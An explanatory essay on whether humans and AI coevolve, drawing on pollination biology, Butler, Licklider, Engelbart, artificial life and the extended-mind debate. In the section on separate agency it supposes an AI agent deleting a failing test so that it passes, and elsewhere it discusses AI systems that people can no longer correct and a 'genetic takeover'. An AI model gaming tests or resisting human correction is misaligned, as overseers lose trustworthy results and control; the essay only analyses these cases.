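# Coevolution of humans and artificial intelligence, and whether the two stay separate

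## What coevolution requires of two parties

*Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo et al., 2025) defines its subject as a process in which humans and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. Each therefore becomes part of the conditions under which the other develops. The word "coevolution" comes from biology, where it describes pairs that are clearly separate, such as plants and the insects that pollinate them. Humans and AI are less clearly two parties, because people build the systems, train them on human writing and then learn from the systems' output.

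### A flower and a fly

In 1862 Charles Darwin tried to explain why *Angraecum sesquipedale*, an orchid from Madagascar, keeps its nectar at the bottom of a spur about 30 centimetres long. He proposed that the orchid and its moth pollinator had evolved in a race. A moth with a longer tongue gets more nectar. An orchid with a longer spur makes the moth push the thick base of its tongue against the flower's reproductive parts, which it must do for pollen to pass between them. Long spurs therefore favour long tongues, and long tongues favour still longer spurs, until something else halts the process, such as the difficulty of flying with an enormous tongue. *Coevolution Between Food-Rewarding Flowers and Their Pollinators* (2010) casts doubt on whether this happened with Darwin's orchid. The orchid is probably too rare to have had much effect on any moth's tongue, and its spur may have grown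 because the plant shifted to moths whose tongues were already long.

Better evidence comes from a fly, *Moegistorhynchus longirostris*, and an iris, *Lapeirousia anceps*. Pauw, Stofberg and Waterman (2009), in *Flies and Flowers in Darwin's Race*, measured how much nectar the fly drank and how many pollen grains the flower received. Both depended on the length of the fly's tongue relative to the flower's tube, so tongue and tube each exert selection on the other. The fly's tongue is about 50 millimetres long, which matches iris tubes of 53 millimetres. *Coevolution Between Food-Rewarding Flowers and Their Pollinators* describes a second form of the iris, with tubes of 28 millimetres, that receives less pollen.

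In a 1980 letter to the journal *Evolution*, the ecologist Daniel Janzen proposed the definition of coevolution that most biologists still cite: a trait in one population evolves in response to a trait in a second population, and the second population then evolves in response to that change. For example, flies evolve longer tongues in response to deep flowers, and the flowers then become deeper in response. One round is enough to meet this definition, though people who apply the word to humans and AI usually have many rounds in mind.

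The definition excludes cases in which only one species adapts to the other. The orchid *Disa nivea* offers no nectar, but it resembles a flower that does, and so tricks another long-tongued fly into visiting. From place to place, its spurs match the length of the local flies' tongues, as do the tubes of the flower it mimics. But the flies gain nothing by matching the orchid, so only the orchid adapts. A close match alone therefore does not show that two species coevolved.

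Later biologists tightened Janzen's definition to require specific, simultaneous, reciprocal adaptation. Yoder (2024) argues in *Don’t ask “when is it coevolution?” — ask “how?”* that this standard never reflected the many ways in which species shape each other, and would relax everything except reciprocity. Two species would then count as coevolving only if each had influenced the other's evolution over a shared history. Domestic cats, for example, have adapted to life with people but have probably not changed human evolution. The strict standard is also very hard to meet. Biologists measured selection on milkweed's toxins 16 years before they measured selection on the monarch butterfly's ability to cope with them, and nobody has documented strict reciprocal selection between yuccas and the moths that pollinate them, a textbook example of coevolution. Since even that case remains open, it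 seems fair to ask for evidence of influence in both directions when somebody claims that humans and AI coevolve.

### Genes, culture and design

Janzen asked for evolutionary change, so it matters what can evolve. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

- Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
- Those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce (differential reproduction).
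- Offspring resemble their parents in how well they do (heredity).

When all three conditions hold, a population will evolve by natural selection, even if it doesn't consist of organisms. Lewontin described RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube. With an inhibitor in the mixture, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so the mutant's share of the population grew. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls Lewontin's version of the conditions perhaps the most commonly cited summary, although he offers two new formulations.

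Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open and explicitly allowed it to be cultural. Genes pass from parents to children, once per generation. Habits, techniques and beliefs pass by teaching and imitation, and can spread from one person to thousands or between people who are not parent and child. *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates* describes how researchers have adapted the mathematics of population genetics to these routes. Deliberate design differs from both because an engineer who foresees a fault can remove it without waiting for the faulty version to lose out to its rivals.

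The three often mix. Since the 1940s, plant breeders have repeatedly released crop varieties that resist a disease, the pathogen has evolved to overcome the resistance, and the breeders have released another variety. The crop changes largely by design and the pathogen by natural selection, but each responds to the other. AI development is similar in some ways, because engineers both design models and choose which of many variants to keep and copy.

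Human genetic evolution takes generations, and ChatGPT has existed for only a fraction of one. *Estimating the human mutation rate from autozygous segments reveals population differences* cites a long-term human generation of 26 to 30 years, and the parents in its sample had mean ages of 27.6 (mothers) and 30.3 (fathers). OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and nobody born since then has had a child. Any response people have already made to such systems must therefore consist almost entirely of learning, culture and institutions, such as a student's habit of drafting with a chatbot, a newspaper's rule about machine-written copy, or a statute. Over centuries, AI might affect who has children, and genes would then respond too, but that process is different and much slower.

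Culture changes quickly enough to take part in coevolution. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* compared measured rates of change and found that cultural rates were significantly faster than biological ones, even after correcting for the length of time over which they were measured. But the speed of cultural change varies. *Schrödinger’s What is Life?* notes that farming and cities took thousands of years to spread, while new electronic gadgets take months. A society may well adopt a new AI system in a few months but need decades to reorganize its schools or courts around it.

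### Four conditions

Frameworks that treat humans and AI as coevolving tend to rest on four assumptions. The list is a synthesis, and not every author would accept all of it.

Coevolution requires two populations that an observer can tell apart. In *Socioduality*, Çögenli (2026) sets a similar requirement for single conversations. There must be "two distinguishable parties", and the AI's answer must depend on the person's move and then visibly enter the person's next one. This is easy to check in a chat because the log shows who wrote each turn. Çögenli distinguishes such exchanges from coevolution, which happens over a longer time and at a larger scale. At that scale, the observer also has to identify which later models descend from which earlier ones, and no log records this for a whole society.

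The two must also have distinct trajectories, meaning that each changes partly for reasons of its own. AlphaGo Zero, a program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself and used no human games. Nobody could have read its style of play off the history of human Go. (People did decide to build it, which is a complication that keeps coming back.)

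Coevolution requires each party to influence the other. When a music service recommends songs, the listeners' choices become data for the next version of the recommender, which in turn affects what they choose. By contrast, a Go player can study AlphaGo Zero's games and change how she plays, but a program that trains only against itself does not change in response to her. She is like the orchid with no nectar, which adapts to a partner that does not adapt back.

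The last assumption is separate agency, meaning that each side has its own goals and makes its own choices. Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to get a failing software test to pass, and the agent deletes the test. One can describe the deletion as the agent's choice or as a tool's faulty execution of a human plan. According to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), writers on "hybrid intelligence", the pooling of human and machine abilities, tend to waver between these descriptions. Biology doesn't help choose between them, since irises coevolve without having goals. Authors assume agency because they want to discuss partnership, trust or loss of control, terms that apply only when there is an agent on each side.

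### Why influence may dissolve the parties

Reciprocal influence, the indispensable condition, may gradually weaken the other three. This does not happen with the fly and the iris because the fly affects which irises set seed but contributes no genes to the seed, so irises still descend only from irises after any number of rounds.

Humans and AI influence each other largely through the same channel that passes on their own traits. A language model learns its habits from text that people wrote. People pick up phrases, methods and opinions from the model and then write more text, which engineers use to train the next model. Each round can pass traits from each party to later generations of the other. After many rounds, it is hard to tell which party a given change came from, or whether a listener's preference is their own if a recommender helped form it.

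*Synthetic Counteradaptation* (2026) centers on a process in which one agent adapts to another's adaptation, which is close to what Janzen asked for. Each cycle needs two agents to start, but the paper ends with the hope of seeing past "dogmatic distinctions between humanity, life and technology", which puts the difference between those agents in doubt.

Coevolution does not necessarily erase the boundary between two parties. Mutual influence can push both to extremes that neither would have reached alone, as it seems to have done with pollinators' tongues and flowers' nectar tubes, and still leave them as distinct as before. How much the boundary between humans and AI has weakened depends on whether one looks at bodies, habits, or decisions. For example, a person who takes half her vocabulary from a chatbot has changed how she speaks but is still biologically human.

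### Three ways the boundary can fail

In fusion, the two parties become one unit. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, descend from free-living bacteria. They still carry their own DNA but now reproduce only inside the cell. Biologists call such a change a transition in individuality, because things that once reproduced independently become parts of something that reproduces as a whole. The parts can still be in conflict. Lewontin described a variant in the mould *Aspergillus*, possibly carried by its mitochondria, that spreads inside the fungus and displaces the normal form, even though a fungus containing only the variant dies.

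Heavy dependence alone would not show that humans and AI had fused. Yuccas and yucca moths depend on each other almost completely and are still two species. Better evidence would be that neither could produce successors without the other, and that human–AI combinations succeeded or failed as units, with stronger competition between combinations than within them.

In subordination, both parties continue to exist, but one loses control over its own direction. The domestic silk moth has its own eggs and genes, yet it can barely fly, and breeders decide which moths mate. One could detect subordination between humans and AI by looking at cases where what suits one side harms the other, and asking which side gets its way and whether the loser can later reverse the result. Either side could become subordinate. Today companies decide which models to train, copy and retire, and *The Coevolution and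 Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) concedes that human organizations may mediate the selection that acts on AI. That looks rather like the relationship between breeder and moth, with people as the breeders. Humans would be the subordinate party in a society that kept its parliaments and firms but could no longer change course when the AI systems running them acted against the change.

Coevolution ends when one party uncouples, meaning it stops responding to the other, even if the other goes on adapting. Plants can evolve traits that help them pollinate themselves, as Anderson (2016) notes in a study of floral tubes. A plant lineage that comes to rely on its own pollen no longer needs the insect, and the length of the insect's tongue no longer affects it. The test for uncoupling is to change one side and see whether the other still responds. If a series of models went on improving after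 developers had cut off all new human text, human ratings and human users, that would be strong evidence of uncoupling on the AI side. A human community whose habits stayed the same whatever new systems appeared would be strong evidence of it on the human side.

### Literal and metaphorical uses

Some authors use "coevolution" literally. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* treats humans and AI systems as populations under selection, and lets AI activity affect human reproduction in a deliberately simplified way. The paper does not require the AI systems to reason strategically about their own survival, because selection can favour a type that has no plans.

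The word "coevolution" can also be used literally without referring to genes. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* applies evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of how strategies spread or decline in a population, to people's use of AI. If people copy one another's habits of delegating work to AI or checking its output, and copy some habits more than others, the habits meet Lewontin's conditions. This would not satisfy Yoder, who wants evidence that each species has shaped the other's genetic diversity, but it is still evolution in a sense that researchers can test.

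If coevolution means only continuous mutual influence, it requires neither heredity nor differential reproduction, and a long marriage would qualify. The biologists Douglas Futuyma and Montgomery Slatkin warned in 1983 that coevolution, defined too broadly, "becomes equivalent to evolution". In writing about AI, a broad definition is more likely to make it equivalent to interaction.

The loose sense of coevolution is still useful as a prompt to look for the return effect, which a study of only one side will miss. If a school buys software to detect machine-written essays, pupils may learn to disguise them, and the software's makers may then respond to the disguises. This kind of escalation requires feedback but not genes. However, the metaphor does not provide the explanation that natural selection gives in biology, where a trait spreads because its bearers leave more copies. Where no such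 copying occurs, saying that an AI system "evolved to please its users" only redescribes the fact that it pleases them. The cause must lie elsewhere, such as in the training procedure or the developer's revenue.

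## Machines as a second species and as partners, 1863 to 1991

In 1863 Samuel Butler described machines as a new kind of life developing alongside people that would one day overtake them. About a century later the Americans J. C. R. Licklider and Douglas Engelbart described computers as partners in human thought. These are the two oldest views behind the idea that humans and AI coevolve. They differ on how separate humans and machines are, and neither is entirely consistent on this point.

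### Butler's mechanical kingdom

Butler was an English writer who spent four years in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived, and in late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue about it in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. In June 1863 he sent the newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius". He expanded the letter in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, as a chapter called *The Book of the Machines* and a two-part continuation, *The Machines*. These chapters present a treatise that persuaded the people of an imaginary country to destroy much of their machinery. It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant any of this, since the same chapters credit a potato with "low cunning" and rank people by their horsepower.

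Butler claimed that machines have ancestors. He wrote that the pocket watch developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that clocks would go extinct if everyone took to watches. He also claimed that machines carry useless remnants of older parts. In *Erewhon*, a man notices a small knob under the bowl of the narrator's tobacco pipe and infers that earlier pipes had a broad, flat base there to keep the hot bowl from marking the table. The narrator later finds that he was right.

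Butler replaced natural selection with usefulness to people, who keep and improve the machines that serve them and abandon the rest. This seems closer to breeding silk moths than to anything in the wild, and it seems to leave machines without a course of their own. *The Machines* argues that the users have little choice either. Machines can't compete with one another directly, so people do it for them, and anyone who neglects the best machinery falls behind competitors and suffers for it.

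Butler answered the objection that machines do not breed by arguing that people could be part of their reproductive system, as the bumblebee is part of red clover's. In his account, red clover sets seed only if a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He also addressed the objection that machines don't produce their own kind, since thimbles are made by machinery and not by other thimbles. A steam engine, he said, is more like a city than an animal. Specialised machines "breed" each of its parts, and another branch of the same system puts the parts together.

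The clover comparison leaves out the engineer's role in design. A bee adds nothing of its own to the seed, whereas an engineer decides what the next engine will be like. People therefore supply the variation as well as the means of reproduction, and machine designs pass from one generation to the next partly through human minds.

Butler thought that machines had changed people just as much. Steam power had allowed the population to grow, he wrote, and suddenly withdrawing it would be like doubling the population with no extra food. If every tool, machine and piece of mechanical knowledge vanished, nearly everyone would be dead in six weeks. He also held that man "thinks as he thinks, and feels as he feels" because of what machines have done to him. Butler was describing coevolution without using the word, but if human character is partly a product of machinery, the two races are less distinct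 than the letter suggests.

Butler compared a steam engine with its driver and argued that the driver is less free than he seems. The engine has to run once the steam is up. The driver can stop whenever he pleases, but he normally pleases to stop only where his employers have told him to, and he drives because he needs food and warmth, much as the engine needs fuel. Butler concluded that man and machine differ mainly in degree. His argument makes them more alike mostly by denying the driver free will, and it gives little reason to think that the engine has goals.

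### Does dependence breed kindness?

Butler expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. In his letter to The Press he argued that this might be rather comfortable. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People depend on domestic animals.
2. People treat those animals, on the whole, with great kindness.
3. Machines will depend on people to build, feed and repair them.
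4. Dependence breeds kindness: rulers who depend on their subjects treat them well.
5. Therefore machines will treat people well.

Butler leaves the fourth premise implicit, and the argument fails without it. The example of farm animals doesn't establish it, because farmers depend on sheep and also eat them. Dependence gives a ruler a reason to keep enough subjects alive and productive, but the ruler can still treat any one of them badly. Butler was either trying to answer this objection or joking when he claimed that eating meat had made animals happier overall and assured his readers that machines could not eat people.

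The machines' dependence on people might also be temporary. Butler says that machines need people to reproduce only until they develop reproductive organs, and he thinks people would like nothing better than to see this happen. People would then have helped to remove the protection that the machines' dependence gives them.

By 1872 Butler had weakened the argument. In the letter it is "reasonable to suppose" that the machines will be kind, but in *The Machines* there is only "reason to hope" so, and they will "rule us with a rod of iron". He also gave the argument to different speakers, who are inclined to submit and see no cause for worry as long as man stays "in any way profitable to the machines". The treatise's author says he has nothing in common with them, and he has already written in *The Book of the Machines* that it will never be safe to put much trust in a machine's moral sense.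 Butler is therefore a poor authority for the claim that dependence will protect humanity, although the conjecture has survived and a 2026 model of human and AI populations tests it formally.

Butler ended the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, people were already slaves. This resembles the test for subordination, which is whether the losing side can still reverse the result. The Erewhonians could still reverse it, and they destroyed everything invented in the previous 271 years. Civil wars followed. But being unable to give something up is weak evidence of being ruled by it, since a diabetic can depend on insulin without being ruled by it.

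One Erewhonian answered the treatise by denying that humans and machines were separate. He called machines "extra-corporeal limbs" and man a "machinate mammal". In his account, a spade lengthens the forearm, a pocketbook holds a man's memory, and a train is a foot that five hundred people can own at once. He said civilisation and machinery had advanced together, "each developing and being developed by the other". This is close to the modern definition of human–AI coevolution, although he thought only one organism was involved. In a later preface to *Erewhon*, Butler traces part of the book to a second newspaper article that treated machines "from a different point of view", apparently this one. He says the article led to a theory he set out in 1877 and still believed. Philosophers took up a related idea, called the extended mind, in 1998.

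### Licklider's fig tree

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) hoped that human brains and computers would soon form a partnership about as close as the one between the fig tree and the small wasp that pollinates it. The tree needs this single species of insect to reproduce. The wasp's larvae live and feed inside the tree's ovary, and the wasp has no other source of food.

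Licklider distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. The first was the "mechanically extended man", a phrase he borrowed from an earlier writer. Here the human operator supplies the initiative, the direction and the standard of success, and the machine only extends his arm or eye. There is only "one kind of organism", as the Erewhonian who regarded machines as limbs also believed. The second was the reverse, in which people do whatever jobs the engineers failed to automate and are there "more to help than to be helped".

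His case for the partnership rested partly on a record he tried to keep, in the spring and summer of 1957, of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by searching for information, calculating, or plotting graphs. For example, he needed to compare six experiments on how background noise affects the intelligibility of speech, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours converting their figures and then saw the answer in a few seconds. He was also embarrassed to find that he often chose problems because the clerical work was feasible.

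Licklider studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate, so the 85 per cent figure is weak evidence about anyone else. Still, the record shows why he wanted people to be able to use a computer while thinking a problem through. Computers at the time could only follow procedures in which a programmer had foreseen every alternative. People often can't specify a problem that fully until they have seen some results, and a computer that answered at once would let them work out the question as they went along.

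He proposed a division of labour. People would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle events that are individually very unlikely but too common in total to ignore. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations, plot the graphs and do the rest of the clerical work. They would also help with diagnosis and pattern recognition, but in a "clearly secondary" role.

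Licklider's partnership is lopsided compared with that of the fig and the wasp. Those organisms each get something they need from the other, but the goals in his scheme are human ones, and he names nothing that the computer gains. The scheme still has much in common with the mechanically extended man. He also doesn't describe repeated rounds of change. Computers improve "almost daily" in his account, but he treats human abilities as more or less fixed, so the partnership involves little coevolution.

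Licklider did think it would sometimes be difficult to separate the partners' contributions. For example, a man and a computer might both find relevant precedents for a decision, and the computer might then suggest the course the man already favoured. An observer could still tell the man from the machine, but could not say which of them had made the decision.

Licklider also doubted that the arrangement would last. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future, and he wrote that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider took this to leave five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative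 in human history. He did not say what would happen to the human partner afterwards, and his comparison with the fig tree and its wasp does not address this, because the fig tree continues to depend on the wasp.

### Engelbart's augmented human

Engelbart worked at the Stanford Research Institute, and his framework implies that Licklider's starting point, a person on one side and a machine on the other, was too simple. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) argued that people rarely tackle a complex problem with their native abilities alone. They use language, artefacts (physical objects, from pencils to computers) and methods, and they need training to use any of these well. He called the whole combination the H-LAM/T system, for a human using language, artefacts and methodology in which he is trained.

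A change to one component can spread through the rest. Engelbart imagined a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy passages from old drafts into a new one, a crude word processor. A writer could use it to put thoughts down in any order and rearrange them later. That would make more complicated arguments manageable, which would make more elaborate files worth keeping. Better tools lead to better ways of thinking, which let people put the tools to still more powerful uses.

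To show how much depends on equipment, Engelbart tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. He wrote more slowly and less precisely, had to write larger if he hurried, and tired his arm by copying the passage twice. He suggested that if nobody had ever had a better pencil, the record keeping behind commerce and government would probably have taken a very different form, and society would have developed differently as a result. The experiment shows that a tool limits what a person can do in the short term. Engelbart's larger hypothesis, that a culture's means of handling symbols shape how its language and thought evolve, goes well beyond that, and he assumed it only for the sake of discussion.

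People's habits also shape their equipment, through the market. Engelbart wrote that new equipment arrives slowly, people adjust their habits a little at a time, and the accumulated adjustments create demand for more radical equipment. He called this an evolutionary process and thought research could speed it up. Engelbart and Lehtman (1988), in *Working Together*, called the "human system" and the "tool system" equally important, and Elon University quotes a 1992 passage in which he asked for explicit attention to their "co-evolution". To illustrate how tools and practices change each other, the Doug Engelbart Institute uses the car, which brought freeways and automatic transmissions but also highway patrols and suburbs.

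Engelbart's unit can be counted as two parties or as one. Physically there are two, and the 1962 report separates processes inside the human from those inside the artefact, with an interface between them. But Engelbart attributed the amplified intelligence to the whole H-LAM/T system. *The Augmentation System Framework* (1988) quotes his 1987 description of people's language, tools, methods and organisations as "one big system that augments human capability".

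So Engelbart's system had two components but one agent, the human, who set the goals. In his account, equipment and habits coevolve. Each can change in response to the other over many rounds, as a pianist's technique and the design of pianos can, without the equipment having interests of its own. This describes mutual influence well, but it does not support the idea of a second party that might become a partner or a rival.

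### Artificial organisms

The idea of machines as a second species returned with artificial life, the study of man-made systems that behave like living ones. In *Artificial Life* (1991), J. Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and Alletta Belin, a lawyer, predicted that a new class of organisms would probably emerge within fifty to a hundred years. People would design the first of them, but the organisms would then reproduce and evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin circulated the paper in 1990, so their earliest date was about 2040.

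They needed a description of life that would apply to things not made of carbon compounds. The properties they listed include self-reproduction, a stored self-description, a metabolism, parts that depend on one another, stability under small disturbances, and the ability to evolve, which they attributed to a lineage rather than an individual. They called the list far from adequate and preferred to treat life as a matter of degree.

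Farmer and Belin's main test case was the computer virus, which then travelled on floppy disks. When a user put an infected disk into a computer, the virus copied itself onto the machine and then onto the next disk. It contained a description of itself, and it used the computer's energy as a biological virus uses a cell's metabolism. They judged that it had most of the properties of life but were unsure about stability and evolution. A random change to a virus program almost always broke it. Viruses did form a clear family tree, but mainly because programmers kept rewriting them.

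Butler's machines, such as steam engines, needed people in order to reproduce. These viruses could already copy themselves, often without the user's knowledge, but needed people in order to change. Farmer and Belin thought that somebody would eventually create a virus with "a robust capacity to evolve", which would not need people for either. Its course would no longer follow its programmer's plans, which comes closer to a distinct trajectory than anything in Butler, Licklider or Engelbart. It would still need computers that people build and power, though, and to uncouple from people it would have to make its own hardware. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown in the 1940s that self-reproducing machines are possible in principle, but nobody had built one that could copy itself from raw materials.

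A simulation called VENUS provided some evidence that programs could evolve without a programmer. Steen Rasmussen and his colleagues took a game in which programs compete for space in a computer's memory, let the programs mutate, and made them use up resources as they ran. Where resources were plentiful, simple programs that copied themselves emerged from partly random starting conditions. These programs could run only inside the simulation, so the result shows that such evolution can happen in a computer prepared for it, but not that a virus would evolve this way on an ordinary computer.

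Farmer and Belin also expected artificial organisms to change extremely quickly, because their reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control. An improvement made in one generation could pass directly to the next, as Jean-Baptiste Lamarck had believed happens in animals. But if humans exercise that control, the organisms depend on their designers for their speed, much as Butler's machines depended on the engineer.

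The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that enthusiasts in the field expected a "co-evolution of carbon-based life forms and silicon-based artificial life" in the twenty-first century. Others expected artificial life to replace humans. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, spoke of a "genetic takeover", and Farmer suggested that humans might be the first species to create its own successors, a claim Butler had made in 1863. Farmer and Belin thought the outcome could be a disaster or humanity's most beautiful creation, and wanted people to start shaping it immediately.

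### The four accounts compared

Engelbart describes most fully how humans and machines influence each other, but his account of them as separate is the weakest. Farmer and Belin come closest to describing a second population that develops independently, but they say less about how people would change in response.

| | Two populations | Distinct trajectories | Mutual influence | Separate agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
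| Butler | Yes, though the theory of limbs denies it | Doubtful, since people select and design the machines | Strong in both directions | Weak; he mostly denies free will to people |
| Licklider | Yes, but joint decisions blur the line | Possible later, if machines think alone | Close cooperation, few rounds of change | People set the goals, at least at first |
| Engelbart | Two components of one system | No; tools and practices develop together | Continuous | One agent, with human goals |
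| Farmer and Belin | Yes | Expected once programs evolve unaided | People design the organisms, which then affect society | Not needed for evolution |

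## Machines as parts of the mind, 1998 to 2026

The Erewhonian who called machines limbs said that a pocketbook held a man's memory. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers used a similar notebook to argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. If their argument also covers AI assistants, some of what an observer would count as AI is already part of the human, and the boundary between the two is not at the edge of the human body.

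### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the entry in his notebook guides his actions the way a stored memory guides hers.

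"The Extended Mind", a 1998 paper by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, relies on what they later called the parity principle. If a process in the world helps with a task, and we would readily call it part of thinking if it happened inside a head, then it is part of thinking wherever it happens. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the mind and about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Players often use the button to find out whether a shape will fit, as well as to put it in place. If a brain implant turned the shape as fast as the button does, we would probably count its work as thinking, and the button does the same job from outside the head.

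A common reply is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and learns where the museum is when he looks. Clark answers in *Memento's Revenge* that one could describe Inga the same way, as believing that her memory holds the address and then consulting it. Nobody describes her that way, because the extra step explains nothing. Clark says Otto uses his notebook so habitually that the step explains nothing in his case either.

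Not every tool counts as part of the mind. Otto's notebook does because he rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting it, can easily get at the information, and automatically accepts what he finds. Clark and Chalmers add that each entry is there because Otto consciously accepted it in the past, but they are unsure whether a belief requires this. Clark later used only constant availability, easy access and automatic endorsement as criteria. By these criteria, a book in Clark's home library is not part of his mind, and neither is Google on a phone, because people don't automatically accept search results.

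The 1998 paper ends with the larger claims that Otto himself is "best regarded as an extended system" and that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. Clark and Chalmers were describing who Otto is, whereas Engelbart, who had also treated a person and their equipment as one system, was describing what that system could do.

### Is being connected enough?

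*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, opens with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of inferring that a thing is part of a thinker's mind from its close connection to the thinker. The nerves that lead to a muscle release what makes it contract, but they are not part of the muscle. An earlier paper of theirs, which Aizawa quotes in *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), uses the kidney as an example. The heart and blood vessels affect how the kidney filters blood, but the filtering happens only in the kidney.

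Adams and Aizawa want an account of what makes a process cognitive, and they propose two conditions. First, the process must involve representations that don't get their meaning from a convention. Ink marks mean "53rd Street" only because people have agreed on what such marks mean, but no agreement fixes what Inga's brain states are about. Second, the process must be of the right causal kind. Human memory follows regularities, such as better recall of the first and last items on a list, that notebooks and tattoos do not share. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what the cognitive is, which somewhat weakens their demand for an account.

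Clark replies that nobody claims the notebook thinks by itself, any more than a single neuron does. He judges it by its role in the rest of Otto's mental life. He also doubts that the brain's own mechanisms have much in common, so he sees no reason to exclude the notebook for working differently. On the question of meaning, he points out that people can reason by picturing overlapping circles, even though the overlap gets its meaning by convention. Adams and Aizawa respond that the convention explains what circles on paper mean, but not how a mental image of them gets its meaning. In any case, they had asked only that a cognitive process contain some representations whose meaning does not depend on convention. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, attributes much of the dispute to "crossed wires" but also identifies a few real disagreements.

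Aizawa's *Notes on Clark's Review 4* (2010) discusses a passage in which Clark suggests that dense two-way connection mainly shows that a component belongs to a system, as it does for the two halves of the brain. Aizawa agrees that connection might show this, but says it leaves open what the component does. For example, knowing that a monitor is part of a computer does not tell us whether the monitor computes.

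One objection to counting a notebook as part of the mind is that it may do nothing like thinking. This objection is weaker for language models. When Adams and Aizawa contrasted brains with consumer electronics, they gave processing language, recognising faces in varied conditions and driving a car as examples of what only the brain could do. Machines now do all three, but they may do so by very different means, and philosophers dispute whether a model's internal states mean anything except by convention. A narrower form of the objection therefore remains.

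A machine that thinks by itself looks more like a second mind than an extension of the first. But Clark and Chalmers say that a spouse, or a waiter who remembers a customer's favourite meals, could hold some of another person's beliefs. The waiter is still a separate person with plans of his own. An AI system could likewise be part of somebody's extended mind and remain separate from that person.

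The parity principle also does not make clear how similar the inner and outer processes must be. Kirchhoff, in *Extended cognition and constitution*, notes that arguments of this type either count too many things as part of the mind, a problem known as cognitive bloat, or leave unsettled how finely to describe the roles being compared. Some theories of distributed cognition rely less on similarity. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) cites work on the actors at the Globe Theatre, who remembered an enormous number of parts with the help of props, plot diagrams and the layout of the stage, even though none of these aids resembles a memory.

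### An AI assistant in place of the notebook

A woman might use the same AI assistant every day for two years, for work and for private matters. The assistant keeps notes about her. The company that trained its model can change the model, the price or the rules whenever it likes.

She has the assistant on her phone and rarely decides anything important without it, so in ordinary weeks it is constantly available. A short outage does not change that, because Clark and Chalmers tolerate brief interruptions and point out that Inga loses access to her memories when she sleeps. That reasoning does not apply if a company permanently withdraws the assistant. Otto could also lose his notebook, but no company has the right to discontinue it. New Scientist reports that Clark worries about how vulnerable people become if they extend their minds into online services that could become unavailable.

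Access is easy when she asks for something she told the assistant last month, but harder when she has to rephrase a question several times and gets different answers. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman, Lucy, who has trouble reaching her own memories, and say they would hesitate to credit her with a belief she could retrieve only by struggling, with mixed results.

Automatic endorsement is the condition that causes the most trouble. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that language models tend to sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, so a sensible user checks what they say, whereas Otto doesn't check his notebook. A model that someone uses well therefore fails the original test and is "consulted, not extended". This uncomfortably implies that an assistant is most fully part of a user's mind if she has stopped asking whether it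 is right. Margondai and colleagues prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's (2019) idea of an "AI extender", which does not require automatic endorsement.

Clark returned to the subject in 2025, in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argues that AI systems can in principle be parts of a mind, and calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep outside help from degrading a person's own thinking. Such habits seem at odds with automatic endorsement, but the two may be compatible if people do most of the checking in advance. People learn that their memory is good for faces and bad for telephone numbers, and then trust it accordingly without testing each recollection. Someone could learn in the same way that her assistant is reliable about grammar and unreliable about case law. The assistant would then be part of her extended mind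 for grammar but not for case law.

Otto's notebook contains only what Otto put there. The assistant's saved notes can be like that, but most of its answers are new to her. If a belief must be something she once accepted, the notes might be part of her mind while the model is not. If past acceptance isn't required, and she consults the assistant about everything and always trusts it, she may already believe whatever it would tell her about Latvian tax law, which looks like a clear case of cognitive bloat. Clark and Chalmers asked whether someone believes what is on a page before reading it, but declined to give a general answer.

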